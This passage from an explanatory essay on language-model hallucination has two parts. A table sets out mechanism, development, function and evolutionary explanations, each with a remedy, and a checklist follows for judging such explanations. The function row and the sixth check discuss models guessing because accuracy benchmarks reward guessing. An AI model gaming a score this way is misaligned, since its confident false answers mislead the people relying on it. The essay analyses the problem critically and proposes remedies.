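| Mechanism | A familiar name suppresses the tendency to decline, even when the model can't recall the fact | Make declining depend on recall of the particular fact | Features for known names are no more active before false answers than before refusals |
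| Development | Overconfident guesses arise along with recall, and post-training teaches the model to decline | Post-train on questions the model gets wrong, and check calibration at each checkpoint | Models learn to recall facts without becoming overconfident about strangers, or decline just as often before post-training |
| Function | Guessing raises accuracy scores, which helped some versions to be chosen | Penalise errors when comparing versions | Company records show that accuracy scores had no influence on which versions they kept |
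| Evolutionary history | Later models may have inherited guessing from parents chosen for accuracy | Choose parents by scores that penalise errors | Models that take nothing from earlier models guess just as often |

A company could combine these remedies, for example by penalising errors when it chooses between versions of a model and training its models to detect when they can't recall a fact.

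If training counts as evolution, some of the evidence belongs under different questions. The account of familiar names still concerns mechanism. Zucchet and colleagues' three phases move from development to evolutionary history, and rewards for right answers in post-training move from development to function. The choice between finished versions still concerns evolution but now acts on whole lineages. Development covers only what happens within a conversation, such as an early mistake that leads to others.

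The evolution view also makes it easy to treat Kalai and colleagues' first argument as the answer about function, although it describes a by-product.

### Checks for judging an explanation

1. Check that the definition picks out one behaviour. "False information" covers both a miscounted letter and an invented birthday, which probably have different causes.
2. Check what a rate leaves out. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in September, which says nothing about how many questions it could answer.
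3. Look for interventions that failed, and ask how strong the successful ones had to be. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.
4. For a claim about what a stage of training changed, ask for checkpoints from before and after it. The pickleball answer came from the finished model in a different format.
5. Check that the systems in the experiment could have behaved otherwise. Zucchet and colleagues' models could not say "I don't know".
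6. Ask whether anyone acted on the supposed incentive. Nine benchmarks that reward guessing do not show how a company trained or chose its models.
7. Do not infer inheritance from the fact that a habit keeps returning. Pretraining on rare facts can produce false answers in each new model.
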